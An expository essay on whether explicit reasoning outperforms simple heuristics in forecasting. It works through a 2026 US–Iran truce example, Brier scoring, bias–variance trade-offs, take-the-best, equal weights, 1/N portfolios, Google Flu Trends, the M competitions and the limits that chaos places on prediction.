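# Can better reasoning beat human heuristics at predicting social and strategic outcomes?

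## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Social forecasting means predicting what people will do, such as who will win an election, whether a truce will hold, or whether a child from a given home will finish school. People mostly use heuristics, which are simple rules that deliberately ignore much of the available information. Two examples are "assume little will change" and "imagine yourself in the other side's place". The alternative is to reason from first principles, deriving the prediction from an explicit model of the causes, or of what the actors want, instead of from past regularities or habit.

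Some outcomes are social in the broad sense that they result from people's ordinary choices and circumstances, such as an unemployment rate, a vote share or the course of one person's life. Others are strategic, such as the outcome of a war or a poker hand, where a few actors each choose based on what they expect the others to choose. It is natural to expect a better reasoner to predict both kinds better, but how much better, and by what means, is hard to settle, partly because people arguing about it often compare different things.

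### One truce, three answers

On 7 April 2026 the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce brokered by Pakistan. Suppose someone had asked that day whether it would still be in force six months later.

The simplest method is to assume no change. There is a truce now, so a forecaster might put the chance of one in October at about 90%. This takes no knowledge of Iran, but the forecaster still has to choose which state of affairs to treat as normal. The two countries were at war a week earlier, and someone who treats the war as normal gets the opposite answer from the same rule.

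A second forecaster looks for a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) followed 190 ceasefires in civil wars and found that 118 of them, or 62%, were over within a year. If they had ended at a steady rate, about six in ten would have lasted six months. Sticher's three-month figures suggest that many ceasefires end early, so one half is a reasonable guess for the share that lasted six months.

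That number depends heavily on how the end of a ceasefire is defined. Sticher counts a ceasefire as over when battle deaths pass a threshold or when the parties replace it with a new ceasefire, which is sometimes progress. Over the whole period of observation, 147 of the 190 ceasefires ended by that definition, but only 73 did when Sticher counted violence alone. The cases are also all from civil wars, and Clayton, Mason and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ceasefires* that wars between states may work differently, for instance because each army can withdraw to its own territory.

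The forecaster could narrow the comparison by type of ceasefire. Clayton and colleagues sort ceasefires into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is only a promise to stop shooting for a while. A preliminary ceasefire adds monitoring or some other check on compliance, and a definitive one adds terms for disarming or merging the forces. If a single battle death counts as the end, Sticher finds that almost 70% of cessations of hostilities were over after three months, against 50% of preliminary and 30% of definitive ceasefires. The Iran truce looks like a cessation of hostilities, which suggests it is less likely to last. The forecaster could instead compare it with other ceasefires in the region. Scholars at American University studied the Israel–Hezbollah ceasefires of 1993, 1996, 2006, 2024 and April 2026 and found that each brought only a temporary pause or a marginal drop in violence.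 But on that list the next ceasefire after 2006 came in 2024, so "temporary" can mean much longer than six months. The data don't show which of these groups is the right one to use.

The third way is to model what each side wants and can do. Wise (2026), *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive*, supplies much of the material and had the advantage of being written six weeks after the truce began. The governments had very little trust in each other and had held one negotiating session, which lasted 21 hours. Public statements mentioned no monitoring and no agreed definition of a violation. The United States can veto enforcement in the UN Security Council. Iran had tied any peace agreement to a lasting ceasefire in Lebanon, where Hezbollah, a main combatant, was not formally a party to the truce. In Wise's view, the truce seemed to hold because Gulf allies such as Saudi Arabia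 refused to help an American operation to escort oil tankers, which Iran had threatened to answer with attacks. Wise expected short truces with fragile extensions until the toll of fighting became unbearable.

So far the model suggests that the ceasefire will collapse, but another part of it suggests the opposite. *Does 'ceasefire' still have any real meaning?*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) commentary that takes Gaza as a main example, describes why both sides may formally keep a broken ceasefire. Whoever declares it over takes the blame for restarting the war, and the weaker side would suffer far more from all-out war than from a bad truce. A forecaster who accepts both parts of the model expects plenty of shooting but no announcement that the truce has ended, and might put 70% on it surviving in name.

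Whether a ceasefire that survives "in name" counts as holding depends on the wording of the question. In October 2025, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked whether the Gaza ceasefire would be in effect on 15 November. Under its rules, reports of violations would not count as an end unless someone explicitly stated that the ceasefire was over. PRIO's argument therefore matters a great deal for this question, and the kind of ceasefire death Sticher describes matters much less. Similar wording may explain an odd-looking price in November 2026 on Polymarket, a prediction market (an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens, so prices can be read as probabilities). *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall 20 Points to 78%* (Petrov, 2026) reports that after US strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, traders cut the odds that the US–Iran ceasefire would hold by 20 points in a day, but only to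 78%.

### Methods, reasoners and machines

The truce example compares a simple rule with a detailed model. But people who ask whether better reasoning beats heuristics often want to know whether a stronger reasoner beats a weaker one, whatever methods each uses. Lately, many want to know whether AI beats humans.

Evidence on one of these questions is easy to mistake for evidence on another. If a regional expert with an elaborate theory loses to an intern with a table of base rates, the simple rule has beaten the detailed model, but this doesn't show that the intern reasons better. If an AI system beats a crowd of people because it looks up base rates more thoroughly than they do, the result favors both the AI and the simple rule. The result also depends on which humans are being compared. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in late 2025 bots were already ahead of the general public but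 still behind the best human forecasters.

A strong reasoner can look at a problem and choose a heuristic, so reasoning and heuristics are not strict opposites. The standard example is Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money optimally among investments, but divided his own money equally. Collins, in *Four perspectives on human decision making*, relays an estimate that the optimising rule would have needed 500 years of data to outperform the equal split. It needs that much because estimating many quantities from few data introduces a lot of error. Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024), in *Simon’s scissors*, propose "meta-heuristics", which are rules for discovering good rules.

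In principle, then, a strong reasoner that can choose any method should never do worse on average than a simple rule, because it could always adopt the rule. That holds only if the reasoner can tell when the rule is the better choice, and having a sophisticated model available creates a constant temptation to use it.

### Where heuristics come from

Some heuristics probably come from evolution. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that animals have always relied on them, and that human heuristics exploit evolved capacities. Other heuristics come from culture, through proverbs, professional lore and military doctrine, which people can follow without knowing why they work. People learn the rest by trying something and seeing what happens.

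These origins give some reason to trust a heuristic on the kind of problem that shaped it, and less reason to trust it on others. A shopkeeper haggles thousands of times and quickly finds out how each attempt went. A foreign minister might deal with a handful of ceasefires in a career, and may never learn whether a failed one would have held with different terms. The minister's heuristics for ceasefires therefore probably come from other kinds of problems.

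Psychologists have studied heuristics in two traditions with rather different attitudes toward them. The older one starts from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who described three heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. With representativeness, people judge how probable it is that a case belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class. With availability, they judge how frequent or plausible something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from a number they already have and adjust it. In the truce example, a forecaster who vividly remembers one spectacular collapse will overrate the chance of another, and one who has just heard "90%" will tend to give an estimate too close to 90%. Tversky and Kahneman called these heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", but the errors they cause are systematic and so don't cancel out over many judgments.

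Gerd Gigerenzer leads the other tradition, which treats heuristics as tools fitted to particular environments. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, agree that heuristics ignore some information but reject the inference that this must reduce accuracy. The inference holds if logic or a statistical model gives the right answer to compare with, but in many real decisions the assumptions behind such models fail, so how well a heuristic works has to be tested. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that relies on more elaborate processing.

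The two camps can describe the same act in opposite ways. Collins notes that the first might see Markowitz's equal split as a failure to use all the information, perhaps because of cognitive limits, while Gigerenzer sees it as a sensible choice for that environment. The dispute matters less for forecasting than its reputation suggests, because neither camp claims that heuristics always fail or always work. Also, unlike the answers to many laboratory puzzles, forecasts can eventually be compared with an outcome to see whose was closer.

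### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of "closer" is the Brier score: take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. For the three truce forecasts it works out like this:

| Forecast that the truce holds | Score if it holds | Score if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| "No change": 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
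| Model of each side: 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Base rate: 0.5 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point. Some studies instead use the scale from the meteorologist Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both "yes" and "no" on a yes/no question. This doubles the scores on yes/no questions, so the 0.09 becomes 0.18 and always answering 0.5 scores 0.50. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should check which scale each one uses.

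If the truce holds, the forecast in the table that took the least effort gets the best score. One question shows almost nothing about who forecasts well, so serious comparisons use dozens or hundreds of questions.

Squaring the error also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the real chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. The average score to expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

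(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when q equals p, so a forecast that is too high or too low makes the expected score worse. The second part does not depend on the forecast. For an event with a 70% chance of happening it is 0.21, so even a forecaster who correctly says 70% averages 0.21 on such events.

Calibration is a separate quality, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Meteorologists check it with a reliability diagram, which plots one against the other (Wilson, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*). Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gave each of Sticher's 190 ceasefires a 38% chance of lasting the year would have been perfectly calibrated on them but unable to tell which were more likely to last. Telling them apart improves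 the score further. If the three classes of ceasefire were equally common, a forecaster who said 50% for every one of them at three months would score 0.25 under the one-death definition. A forecaster who knew only the class, and said 30%, 50% or 70% accordingly, would score about 0.22. Differences between Brier scores can be this small even when one forecaster knows something fairly informative that the other doesn't.

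### Why a score needs company

Lower Brier scores are better, but how good a score is depends on how often the predicted events happen. If the questions are about rare events, such as coups, that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who scores 0.06 has done worse than someone who answers 5% to every question, which scores 0.0475. If the questions split evenly between yes and no, a forecaster who scores 0.20 has done better than someone who answers 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

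The sticky note is a baseline, a simple reference forecast such as "no change" or the historical average that a better method must beat. Wilson's course also covers the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. The coup forecaster gets −0.26 and the other one +0.20, which puts them in the right order. A baseline based on chance can also differ from 50%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasters' estimates in that large forecasting tournament were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, while chance would have given 47%.

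Even with a baseline, two forecasters need to answer the same questions, or the one who picks easier questions will score better. They should also answer at the same time, because someone forecasting the day before a deadline can use news that wasn't available earlier. The time between a forecast and the event is called its horizon. AI Impacts cites a comparison in which superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy, did better 300 days ahead than regular forecasters did 100 days ahead. The horizons differed, but the result is still informative because the longer horizon put the superforecasters at a disadvantage.

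Forecasting usually gets harder as the horizon lengthens, but how quickly it does so depends on the subject. AI Impacts compares weather, where information is useful for only days, with climate, where it stays useful for decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which could not all be resolved until 2022. They concern national borders and countries' nuclear status, which seldom change, so "no change" is a very hard baseline to beat even over decades.

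If p is the best probability anyone could have reached with the information obtainable at the time, then the leftover term in the formula, p(1 − p), averaged over the questions, is the irreducible uncertainty, the part of the error that no reasoner could remove. This is the hardest quantity to estimate. Headroom is the gap between the best human accuracy and the best accuracy attainable by any reasoner. Say the best humans score 0.20 on a set of questions. If the irreducible uncertainty is 0.19, a superintelligent forecaster would be barely distinguishable from them, and if it is 0.10, they are missing a great deal.

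Nobody observes the error floor directly. If a new forecaster beats the best humans on a large enough set of questions, there was room to improve, but a failure to beat them doesn't show that there was none. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, analysed 205 episodes of peace since 1990 and found it difficult to explain statistically why peace lasts. Much of it may be chance, or the deciding facts, such as what a commander privately intends, may never get into a data set. An intelligence service reading both sides' cables would face a lower floor than an academic with only that data set, so anyone who claims that an outcome was unpredictable has to specify what the forecaster could have known.

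## Why a simple rule can predict better than a detailed model

A crude rule sometimes predicts better than a careful model that uses the same information. Both face the same error floor, so the difference comes from the error above it. That error has two sources, and adding detail to a model usually reduces one while increasing the other.

### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that a hundred analysts build the same kind of model to predict a party's vote share, each from a different sample of past elections. Their predictions for the next election will differ because their samples do. For any such method,

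expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the average of the hundred predictions and the best prediction anyone could make. If the economy matters and the method ignores it, adding more past elections won't remove the resulting bias. Variance measures how far the individual predictions scatter around their own average, which they do because the method estimates from a limited sample. Noise is the uncertainty that no method can remove, which for a yes/no event is the p(1 − p) in the Brier score formula. The terms add up exactly because the scatter and the noise each average out to zero and are unrelated to each other.

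Suppose a simple rule is off by 2 percentage points on average, so its bias² is 4, and its variance is 1. A detailed model has no bias, but the analyst has to estimate many quantities from n past cases, which gives it a variance of 180/n.

| Past cases | Rule: bias² + variance | Model: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 36 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 180 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

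The rule predicts better with 20 cases, the two do equally well with 36, and the model predicts better with more. With one election every four years, collecting 36 cases takes about 140 years. Noise adds the same amount to both errors. If it added 10, the total error with 20 cases would be 15 for the rule and 19 for the model, so the gap would still be 4.

A model with high variance overfits, which means it treats accidents of the available data as lasting patterns. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, give an example with New York's daily temperatures. They fitted polynomial curves to the figures for 2004. The higher a polynomial's degree, the more often it can bend. A 4th-degree curve missed the 2004 temperatures by 5.1°F on average, and a 25th-degree curve by only 4.3°F. But when they used the same curves to predict 2005, the 4th-degree curve did best, and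 the error grew as the degree rose further. The extra bends had presumably followed the warm and cold spells of 2004, which didn't return on the same dates. Curves of the 2nd and 3rd degree did worse than the 4th in both years, so a model can also be too simple.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some scale. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, applied it to the question of which of two German cities has more people. It goes like this:

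1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you know both, check the cue with the highest validity, meaning the one that is right most often when it tells two cities apart. Having a football team in the top league has a validity of 87%: in pairs where only one city has a team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time.
3. If one city has the cue and the other doesn't, stop and choose the city that has it.
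4. Otherwise go to the next-best cue. If the cues run out, guess.

Nothing further down the list can change the choice, so a football team outweighs a university, an intercity train stop and state capital status combined.

The test used nine cues and all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying knowledge of the cities and compared take-the-best with five methods that use all the cues. One was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit the data, allowing for overlap between cues. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of pairs right and regression got 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up, on average, fewer than six of a possible 20 pieces of information per pair.

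This is weaker evidence about prediction than its fame suggests. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the same 83 cities on which they tested them, so overfitting couldn't hurt the regression. They also took the order of cues for take-the-best from the full data. The near-tie therefore shows that ignoring most of the information reduced accuracy very little here, but not that it helps with new cases. Two of the five rivals did much worse, at about 62%, but weighting had little to do with it. They often picked a city the simulated person had never heard of over a familiar one with many missing features. The gap disappeared once Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the rule "choose the city you've heard of".

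A proper test trains each method on some cases and has it predict others. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test on 20 data sets in 1999. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), the result against regression held in 19 real-world tasks besides the city task, and in the city task take-the-best nearly always beat more sophisticated methods when the learning sample was small. Sample size matters a lot. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100, the crossover in the table above.

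### Equal weights

Another way to simplify is to keep all the cues but give them equal weight instead of estimating how much each one matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) used this method to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The cues were an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Regression weights estimated on half of the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Putting the three cues on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

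Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per cue before its weights predict better than equal ones. Half of 111 students is about 18 per cue, so the fitted weights predicted worse than equal ones at roughly the sample size where they should have started to predict better.

Equal weighting still depends on human judgment, because someone has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the cues. For example, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

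Experts make errors partly because they are inconsistent. A linear model fitted to an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert. In one study that Dawes reviews, University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and every model predicted better than the student whose judgments it was fitted to. Although such a model contains no knowledge that the expert lacks, it applies the expert's policy the same way every time, whereas the expert's answers vary with context and irrelevant details.

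### Portfolios and the 1/N rule

The equal split that Markowitz chose for his own savings is called 1/N, where N is the number of investments. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 more elaborate methods on seven data sets of investment returns and found that none was consistently better.

The earlier working paper, *1/N* (2006), describes the test. Each method chose a portfolio using the past 60 or 120 months of returns, held it for a month, then repeated the process with the window moved forward a month. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by how much the returns fluctuate. On a data set of American stock-market sectors, Markowitz's optimal portfolio would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if an investor had known the whole history in advance. Investors who had to estimate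 that portfolio as they went along would have got 0.08, while the equal split got 0.19. The optimal portfolio was therefore twice as good as the equal split, but nobody could find it from the data available at the time.

A two-asset example in the paper shows how a small estimation error can badly distort the recommended portfolio. Both assets have a true return of 8% a year, carry the same risk, and move almost in step, so the right choice is to put half the money in each. If the investor estimates 9% for the first asset instead of 8%, the formula recommends putting 635% of the money into it and minus 535% into the other, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The errors were worse with real data. On the international data set, the recommended share for a world stock index ranged from about −80,000% to +256,000%.

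With 25 assets, the formula needs 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that for American stocks, Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months of data to be expected to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (the 500 years mentioned earlier) with 50. They recommended the equal split as a baseline, not as an investment strategy.

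*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no method beat 1/N on every dataset, but more methods beat it on at least one. The plain Markowitz portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N on one set of 24 assets, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industry portfolios. An investor choosing between the two methods would have needed to know beforehand which would do better on the assets in question.

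### One number against Google

Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. Its first version combined 45 variables, chosen from 50 million search queries, and tracked the official figures closely until it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google's engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the service overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013. Google closed it in 2015.

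*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only last week's share of doctor visits that were for flu and predicts the same share for this week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

The two methods used different information, which complicates the common view of this result as a victory of simplicity over big data. Google aimed to estimate flu without waiting for official reports, while the rule uses only the latest official report. A regression on that same number performed about as well as the rule. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the comparison with the figures as first published, before later corrections, the regression was slightly ahead, with an average error of 0.24, against 0.27 for the rule and 0.42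 for Google. They also tried another very simple rule, that flu will be at the same level as in the same season a year earlier, and it had an error of 0.73. Having a fresh, direct measurement of the thing to be predicted mattered more than the simplicity of the rule.

Google's model also failed for reasons other than overfitting. It had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. People may also have searched for flu because it was in the news, not because they were ill. In both cases, the link between searches and illness changed after Google estimated it, which introduced a new bias.

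Katsikopoulos and colleagues list other cases closer to ordinary social prediction. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model of buying behaviour. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model had equal error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite Allan Lichtman's checklist for predicting American presidential elections, which by their count had been right every time since 1984. In 2024 it wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win. Its earlier record was weak evidence because it covered only ten elections, several of which were easy to predict.

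### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

Some psychologists conclude from results like these that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Parpart and colleagues use a proof and simulations to argue that this is a mistake.

They start from ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

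If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink toward zero and depend less on chance variation in the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and θ is the strength of that belief. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the forecaster already knows which way each cue points. The weights then become equal to each other as the prior gets stronger without limit. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two options, so the forecaster ends up simply counting the cues in favour of each. A different prior, which plays down the overlap between cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

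On this account, a person who counts cues has an infinitely strong prior belief that all cues matter equally, so no evidence can change it. A prior of finite strength should predict better because it leaves some room to learn. Parpart and colleagues tested this on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and a prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every data set and at every training sample size.

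In their simulations, regression beat counting even without a helpful prior when the directions of the cues were fixed in advance. In the earlier contests, the regression had to estimate from the data whether each cue counted for or against, and it sometimes got the sign wrong. So part of the advantage that people credit to simple rules seems to come from knowing the cues' directions, which the rule's user often does and which the regression was not given. Dawes's equal weights also relied on this knowledge.

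The argument against "less is more" as a principle seems right to methodologists and forecasters only up to a point, because it shows that a better prior exists but not that a forecaster will find it. How strong the prior should be depends on the problem. The portfolio study included Bayesian methods designed for this purpose, which pulled the estimated returns part of the way toward a common value. One of them, the Bayes-Stein method, still relied too much on the estimated returns, and it had a lower Sharpe ratio than the equal split on every data set reported except the one with only three assets. The most successful of the 14 methods was a stricter intermediate approach that ignored the estimated returns, used only the risks and correlations, and banned negative holdings.

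Reasoning from first principles can also help here. A causal model has quantities to estimate, so the same arithmetic applies to it as to any other model. But understanding the causes can settle some of those quantities before any data come in, for instance by ruling out that higher unemployment helps a government get re-elected. This lowers the variance without adding bias if the theory is right, but a wrong theory adds bias that more data may not remove.

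### What changed in the forecasting competitions

The longest-running evidence on simple and complex methods comes from forecasting competitions organised by Spyros Makridakis. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon tested 22 methods on 111 series of business and economic data. Goldstein and Gigerenzer recount that a very simple method that gave most weight to recent observations predicted better than more complex ones, and that some statisticians responded by doubting Makridakis and Hibon's competence. Makridakis then invited the experts to submit their own forecasts. In the first three of these "M competitions", held between 1982 and 2000, relatively simple methods and averages of several methods did as well as sophisticated ones.

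The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series, and some of the more complex methods came out clearly ahead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fifth, in which entrants predicted four weeks of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart shops. They had more than five years of past sales, along with prices, promotions and holidays. The winning method was LightGBM, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

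A single product in a single shop has about 1,900 days of sales, many of them zero, and a complex model fitted to that alone would probably overfit. But the entrants could train one model on all the products and shops together, which gave them some 58 million daily figures. The model could use what it learned about holidays from one brand of crisps to improve its forecasts for another. Pooling the data lowers the variance without introducing a simple rule's bias. It works because the series resemble each other, whereas those in earlier competitions were mostly unrelated.

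Even so, only 7.5% of the teams in M5 beat the best of the simple benchmarks, a version of exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight. A complex method can win when there is enough data, but a typical user of complex methods may not. Beating the old benchmarks also doesn't always take much complexity. Bagdonas (2025) found that modern but very light linear models beat the traditional benchmarks on the M5 data by wide margins, with forecasts comparable to those of much more demanding methods.

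Developers of pretrained time-series models have since extended pooling beyond one company. They train a single network on series from many fields, then apply it to series outside its training data. In Parpart's terms, the network's prior comes from other problems. This should work better the more a new series resembles the training series, and sales at two supermarkets are more alike than two wars are.

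### When each side has the advantage

A forecaster needs more data when there are more things to estimate from it and when the outcome is less predictable. Noise adds the same amount to both methods' errors on the next case, but noise in the past cases also makes the model's estimates worse, so the 180 in the example would be larger in a noisier field. Goldstein and Gigerenzer cite an analysis that found equal weights typically match or beat regression weights when the cues together explain half or less of the variation in the outcome. In social prediction, the cues often explain less than half.

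More data helps only if the future resembles the period the data came from. Suppose that conditions change, and the model in the first example is now off by 3 points on average while the rule is unaffected. The model's error becomes 9 + 180/n, which stays above 9 however many old cases it uses, while the rule's error stays at 5. A rule based on the latest observation adapts quickly to such changes because it doesn't rely on older data, but it can reflect a turning point only after it has happened. This delay adds a week of error to a flu forecast, but it matters more for a truce, where the turning point may be the only thing anyone wanted to predict.

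Each extra cue adds a weight to estimate, and the pattern of the cues affects which simple rule is likely to work. Goldstein and Gigerenzer summarise the research as showing that take-the-best does relatively well when one cue is much better than the rest and the cues overlap, since the ignored cues would mostly repeat the information in the first. Counting does relatively well when the cues are about equally good and overlap little. The 1/N rule benefits from a large N because the optimiser then has more quantities to estimate and can make more errors. Large social surveys can have this problem in an extreme form. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, researchers had thousands of variables on each of a few thousand families.

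People who forecast wars have few past cases to learn from, many possible cues, and conditions that keep changing. By Dawes's ratio, the 190 ceasefires in Sticher's data are enough to fit weights for about 9 to 12 cues, assuming that ceasefires from the 1990s still help predict one in 2026.

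## Theoretical limits on predicting social outcomes

More data and better prior knowledge can reduce bias and variance, but not noise. Three lines of theory try to explain where some of this noise comes from and why even a perfect reasoner would face it. Small errors can grow until they make a forecast useless, people can change the outcome by reacting to a forecast, and reasoners who try to predict each other can make each other's predictions wrong. All three have been proved in some settings, but the proofs cover less than people often assume.

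### Errors that grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is δ₀, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

T is the horizon beyond which the forecast is useless, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Better measurement reduces δ₀ and so lengthens T, but because T depends on the logarithm of δ₀, each extra day of forecast requires multiplying the precision by the same factor.

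Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analyzed a simplified pinball table. The ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. If the ball is launched twice, on paths a tiny distance d apart, the two paths hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its edge faces in slightly different directions, so they bounce off at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart.

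So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an atom's width (10⁻¹⁰ m) into 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the centre of a disk that the other misses. If time is measured in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
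|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12.0 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it but adds only 4.3 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. It is still possible to do better than a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, but this requires better instruments, since the geometry is already easy.

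The best-known chaotic system is the weather. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the limit of useful weather simulations at about 10 days, after which they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Longer simulations still produce realistic weather, but it doesn't match what actually happens. Suppose July temperatures in some city have a standard deviation of 3°C, and so a variance of 9. Always forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of 9. Forecasting with a simulation that is uncorrelated with the real weather gives 18, because the simulated temperature varies around the average as much as the real one does, and the two variances add. Meteorologists can remove the extra 9 by averaging many simulations with slightly different starting points, but once the simulations are uncorrelated with the real weather, this only reproduces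 the historical average.

The long-run average of a chaotic system remains useful because we can often predict how much time the system will spend in each state over many years, even though we can't predict its state on a given day. Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the long-run frequencies change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several lasting patterns, depending on how it starts. For example, if a region can settle into either a long peace or a series of wars, an average over both describes each poorly.

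Estimates of the limit can also be wrong. Meteorologists have usually said that day-to-day weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had some skill for about 33 days, and across 732 forecasts the adjustment reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. But the same starting conditions reduced a second model's errors by only 21% at best, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) got similar gains by adjusting GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions. Some of the error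 that people blame on chaos may therefore be model error, which a better reasoner could reduce. But nobody has yet shown how to find such starting conditions without knowing the later weather.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the comparison with weather to people. Where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second, so even a very detailed simulation of someone's brain could soon diverge from the real one. A person who imagines being in that someone's place uses a similarly designed brain to produce a typical response. This could predict better than the detailed simulation for the same reason that historical averages predict better than a long weather simulation.

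There are a few reasons to doubt this. Someone with a working brain simulation could run it many times to see which responses were typical, as meteorologists do with weather models. Chaos in the neurons also doesn't have to affect behaviour. People asked for their own name give the same answer every time, whatever their individual neurons are doing. And the comparison leaves out models that don't simulate neurons at all, such as a regression on what thousands of people did in similar situations.

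It is also unclear how much of social life is chaotic. According to AI Impacts, scientists understand fluids well enough to prove their motion is chaotic, but chaos is hard to prove in markets, traffic or whole brains, which may look erratic for other reasons. For most social systems, chaos is a conjecture. Nobody knows the value of λ for an election or a truce, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many weeks ahead either is predictable.

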